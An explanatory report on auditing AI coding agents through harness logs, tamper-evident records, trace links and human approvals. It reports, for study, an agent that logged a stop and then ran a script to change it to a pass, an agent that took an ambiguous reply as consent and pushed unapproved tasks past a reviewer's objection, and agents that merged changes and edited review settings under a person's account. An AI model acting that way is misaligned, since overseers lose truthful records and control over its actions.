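The auditor may have to rely on a log from the harness, the program that runs the model, calls its tools and records what happens. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked whether someone who was absent during the run could check such a log. In all 16 agent frameworks it examined, only the harness wrote the log. Logs can lose information unintentionally. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left out tool calls that the model had made, and the logs still seemed complete.

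The researchers also made a single careful change to each of 115 logs, such as turning a failed test into a passed one. Of the three models tested, the one best at telling altered logs from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the clean logs. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the clean logs. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%, respectively. An auditor therefore shouldn't expect to find a careful omission by reading closely.

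Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of what passed between the harness and the model. In one experiment, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. A company could get a similar ledger by sending its agents' traffic through a gateway that another team runs. The comparison would show whether the agent made an edit, but not whether the edit served R7.

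Many suppliers instead offer a log that reveals tampering. In a hash chain, each entry includes a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. The company that owns the log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so someone outside the company has to hold a recent one for comparison. *TraceCoder* never overwrites a row in its repair history, but the history needs the same protection because anyone with access to the local database file could edit it.

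A Merkle tree makes it quicker to prove that a log contains a particular entry. A program combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one is left. To prove that a log of 300 links contains a particular one, the company needs to supply at most nine fingerprints, one for each level of the tree. Certificate Transparency, the public log of website security certificates, works this way. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a 3-kilobyte proof was enough for a log of 80 million events.

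None of this helps if an entry was false when the harness wrote it. Dai and colleagues gave one harness a hash chain, then made it omit a reply from the model in 14 runs and insert a made-up sentence in another 14. The chain verified as intact in all 28 runs. Similarly, if an agent wrongly cites R7 on the retry, a signed log will preserve the wrong link. Zhao proves that signatures on a company's own records can't establish that those records are complete.

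### Links filled in just before the audit

A log that nobody can alter is most useful for showing when each link was added. Suppose the code is a year old and most of its links were added in the two weeks before the audit. Those links were probably recovered from the finished code, so even the correct ones are not evidence of why the agent wrote it.

Dates stored in Git are not enough to settle this, because a developer can set a commit's date to anything. The auditor should use the times that the hosting service recorded, or ask for the trace record as it stood at an earlier release. If the company can't produce one, she should treat the links as recovered.

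Links added late are also prone to bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that documents written mainly to meet a documentation requirement are likely to be written after the fact and to suffer from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who has to fill an empty row for R7 by Friday will look for code that could count as implementing it, and is unlikely to look for refunds that bypass it.

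### A workflow whose main agent kept the log

In Abdo and Brom's November 2026 study, the main agent kept the log of its own checks. Their workflow for Claude Code has six stages: a record of decisions, a specification, a plan, a list of tasks, execution and archiving. The user approves the document from each stage before the next begins. A reviewing agent, which can read files but not change them, checks each document against a fixed list of defects.

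The study covered nine pieces of work from seven projects, done in September and October 2026. Four were software, including a numerical solver, and five were books, a research dossier and similar documents. The agents completed 288 of 581 planned tasks. When the reviewing agent first reviewed each of 20 documents, it reported a problem serious enough to block progress in 15 of them, including every specification and task list. Nobody established how many of these problems were real. The reviewer was less independent than intended, because 39 of the 81 recorded requests to it included comments from the main agent, such as claims that earlier problems had been fixed.

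The main agent stopped after only four of the 11 checks in which it recorded undeclared changes. In another check, it logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script targeted the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log. The agent still checked the next tasks four minutes later, without hearing from the user. Abdo and Brom know about the attempted change because they had the full transcript of the session. If the script had worked, an auditor with only the log would have seen an ordinary pass.

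The same project shows how approval can fail even when a person has to give it. The main agent asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. It took an ambiguous reply as consent to replace them and added four tasks to a list the user had already approved. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the main agent edited them and sent them out within two minutes. The users later had the replacement undone. An auditor should therefore compare the approved task list with the one the agents carried out.

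The log did have practical value in one project, which ran in eight rounds over fifteen days, because the agent could use it and the ticked-off tasks to find its place after each interruption. But nobody can now repeat the 247 checks, because only 38 file inventories survive, all at the level of whole rounds. The inventories also recorded each file's size and modification time rather than a fingerprint of its contents. Six of the 11 recorded cases came from a program that synchronised the files with cloud storage, and the check couldn't distinguish these from changes that mattered.

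The study's evidence has a similar weakness. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow they studied. Claude Code analysed logs that Claude Code had written, and no second person classified the cases. Main transcripts survive for only three of the seven projects. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the approvals and checks prevented anything. It is better evidence of how such a log can go wrong than of how often it does. Abdo and Brom suggest that an ordinary program should compare fingerprints, save every inventory and enforce the stop, but they haven't tried this.

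### The case for keeping imperfect links

Suppose a refund of 600 euros has left the payments company with only one approval. Even the record that omits 173 links gives the investigator a useful start. It lists two or three files for an average requirement, and a given R7 file has about a 42% chance of being among them. Three files picked at random would have a 1.5% chance of including it. If the fault isn't in the linked files, she has lost little time, as long as she knows the list is incomplete and keeps looking.

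Mäder and Egyed's experiment with ready-made links supports this argument, although an incomplete record would probably help developers less.

Supporters also expect records to identify who made a decision. Manji's records showed which account had approved each change, which version it had approved, and often whether an agent had sent the approval. They could not show who had made the decision, and Manji concludes that nobody can reconstruct this now. To identify the person, the company has to record the decision when it happens, in a place where an agent can't write.

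### The case that records displace scrutiny

The accounting scholar Michael Power argues in *The Audit Society* (1999) that audits impose their own values on organisations and often do unintended harm. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), he describes how this happens. Organisations build reporting systems so that auditors can inspect them, and the staff who produce the reports gradually come to treat them as facts about performance. In a software company, developers might let an agent cite R7 on anything to do with refunds because uncited code fails a check. The share of code with links would rise, and managers would take this as progress.

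Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised a related objection to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to operate. She argued that people who write them tend to look for support for the claim that the system is safe, and that reviewers share this bias. She set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) and summarised them in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that this bias is extremely hard to remove.

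Leveson also doubted that regulators had enough staff to challenge such arguments. Norway had about 100 people doing compliance and audit work on 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. An auditor with a workload like the American one is likely to accept a full matrix and skip the slow search for missing links.

The critics' strongest example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Haddon-Cave (2017), who had led the official review, told a nuclear industry audience that the aircraft had been declared safe in its safety case "when manifestly it was not", and that obvious risks had been missed. He partly blamed a culture of "paper safety", prior assumptions that the aircraft was safe, and audits of process alone. A trace audit that samples only recorded links could fail in much the same way.

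Peter Wilkinson helped develop the British offshore safety case regime, so he had a stake in it. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he objects that Leveson's 2011 paper relied too heavily on Nimrod and gave no source for its statement that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases. He agrees that confirmation bias is a danger, but thinks the remedy is a regulator who rigorously challenges the argument. He also quotes a 2003 literature review which found that, for some companies, preparing a safety case was the first time they had examined their operations in a structured way. That is a real benefit, though the review covered perceived advantages rather than accidents prevented.

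Neither side has good measurements. In *Safety Cases* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work in the field, judge the evidence for the method's value to be poor. They add that this doesn't mean the method is ineffective, since almost any safety activity is hard to evaluate.

Leveson's objections apply less to trace links than to free-form safety arguments. She prefers detailed rules and cites civil aviation as a success. In testimony published as the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she praises the strong aviation standards of RTCA, which developed DO-178C, the standard that requires trace links. Her warning about paperwork still matters, because an agent can produce the links such a rule requires without anybody thinking about safety.

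Power's later article also stops short of condemning audit trails, arguing that they can make a value visible inside an organisation that might otherwise neglect it. At the payments company, the rule about two approvals may get more attention once somebody has to show where the code enforces it.

A company can see which effect is stronger by looking at what people change in response to its audits. If they regularly fix code or clarify a requirement, the audits are directing attention to the software, but if they only add links, the audits are probably a paperwork exercise.

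### Naming a person and giving that person control

If a trace record names the head of finance as the owner of R7, an investigator knows whom to ask, but being named gives her no power over the code. According to Leveson's testimony, control requires a means of acting on the process, feedback about the results, and an accurate understanding of how the process works. Suppose the head of finance can't stop a release, never hears what agents have changed, and wrongly believes that the system sends each refund once. She could not have prevented the duplicate refund, but an investigator relying on the record would blame her.

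A person with full authority may still have little control. Manji could refuse any change at the startup, but the lead's account merged 317 changes in 15 working days, or about 21 a day. Agents carried out nearly all of those merges. They also made every change to the review settings that Manji found in the saved sessions.

An engineer at the same startup did examine changes, and approved two of them on the condition that someone also fix a misleading figure. The site recorded two ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both changes without the fix. Manji concludes that reviewers who have a condition should request changes instead of approving. The engineer also used agents to read the code and draft the reviews, and usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line". Manji therefore advises teams to define what an approval means. At the payments company, an entry could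 state that the reviewer compared the approval check with R7 but did not read the rest of the refunds file.

Manji proposes giving each agent its own account, counting only people's approvals, and letting only people change the review settings. The startup had not yet tested these measures. They would make it harder for an agent to approve something in a person's name, but they wouldn't give people more time to read what they approve.

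An auditor can test for control by asking a few of the people named in the record what they saw before they approved, whether they could have stopped the release, and when they last refused something. She can then look for the refusals. At Manji's startup, reviewers requested changes on 18 of 344 pull requests in the final three weeks, so at least some reviews led to objections. If a named approver has never refused or altered anything in hundreds of decisions, the auditor should find out how much that person reads before approving.
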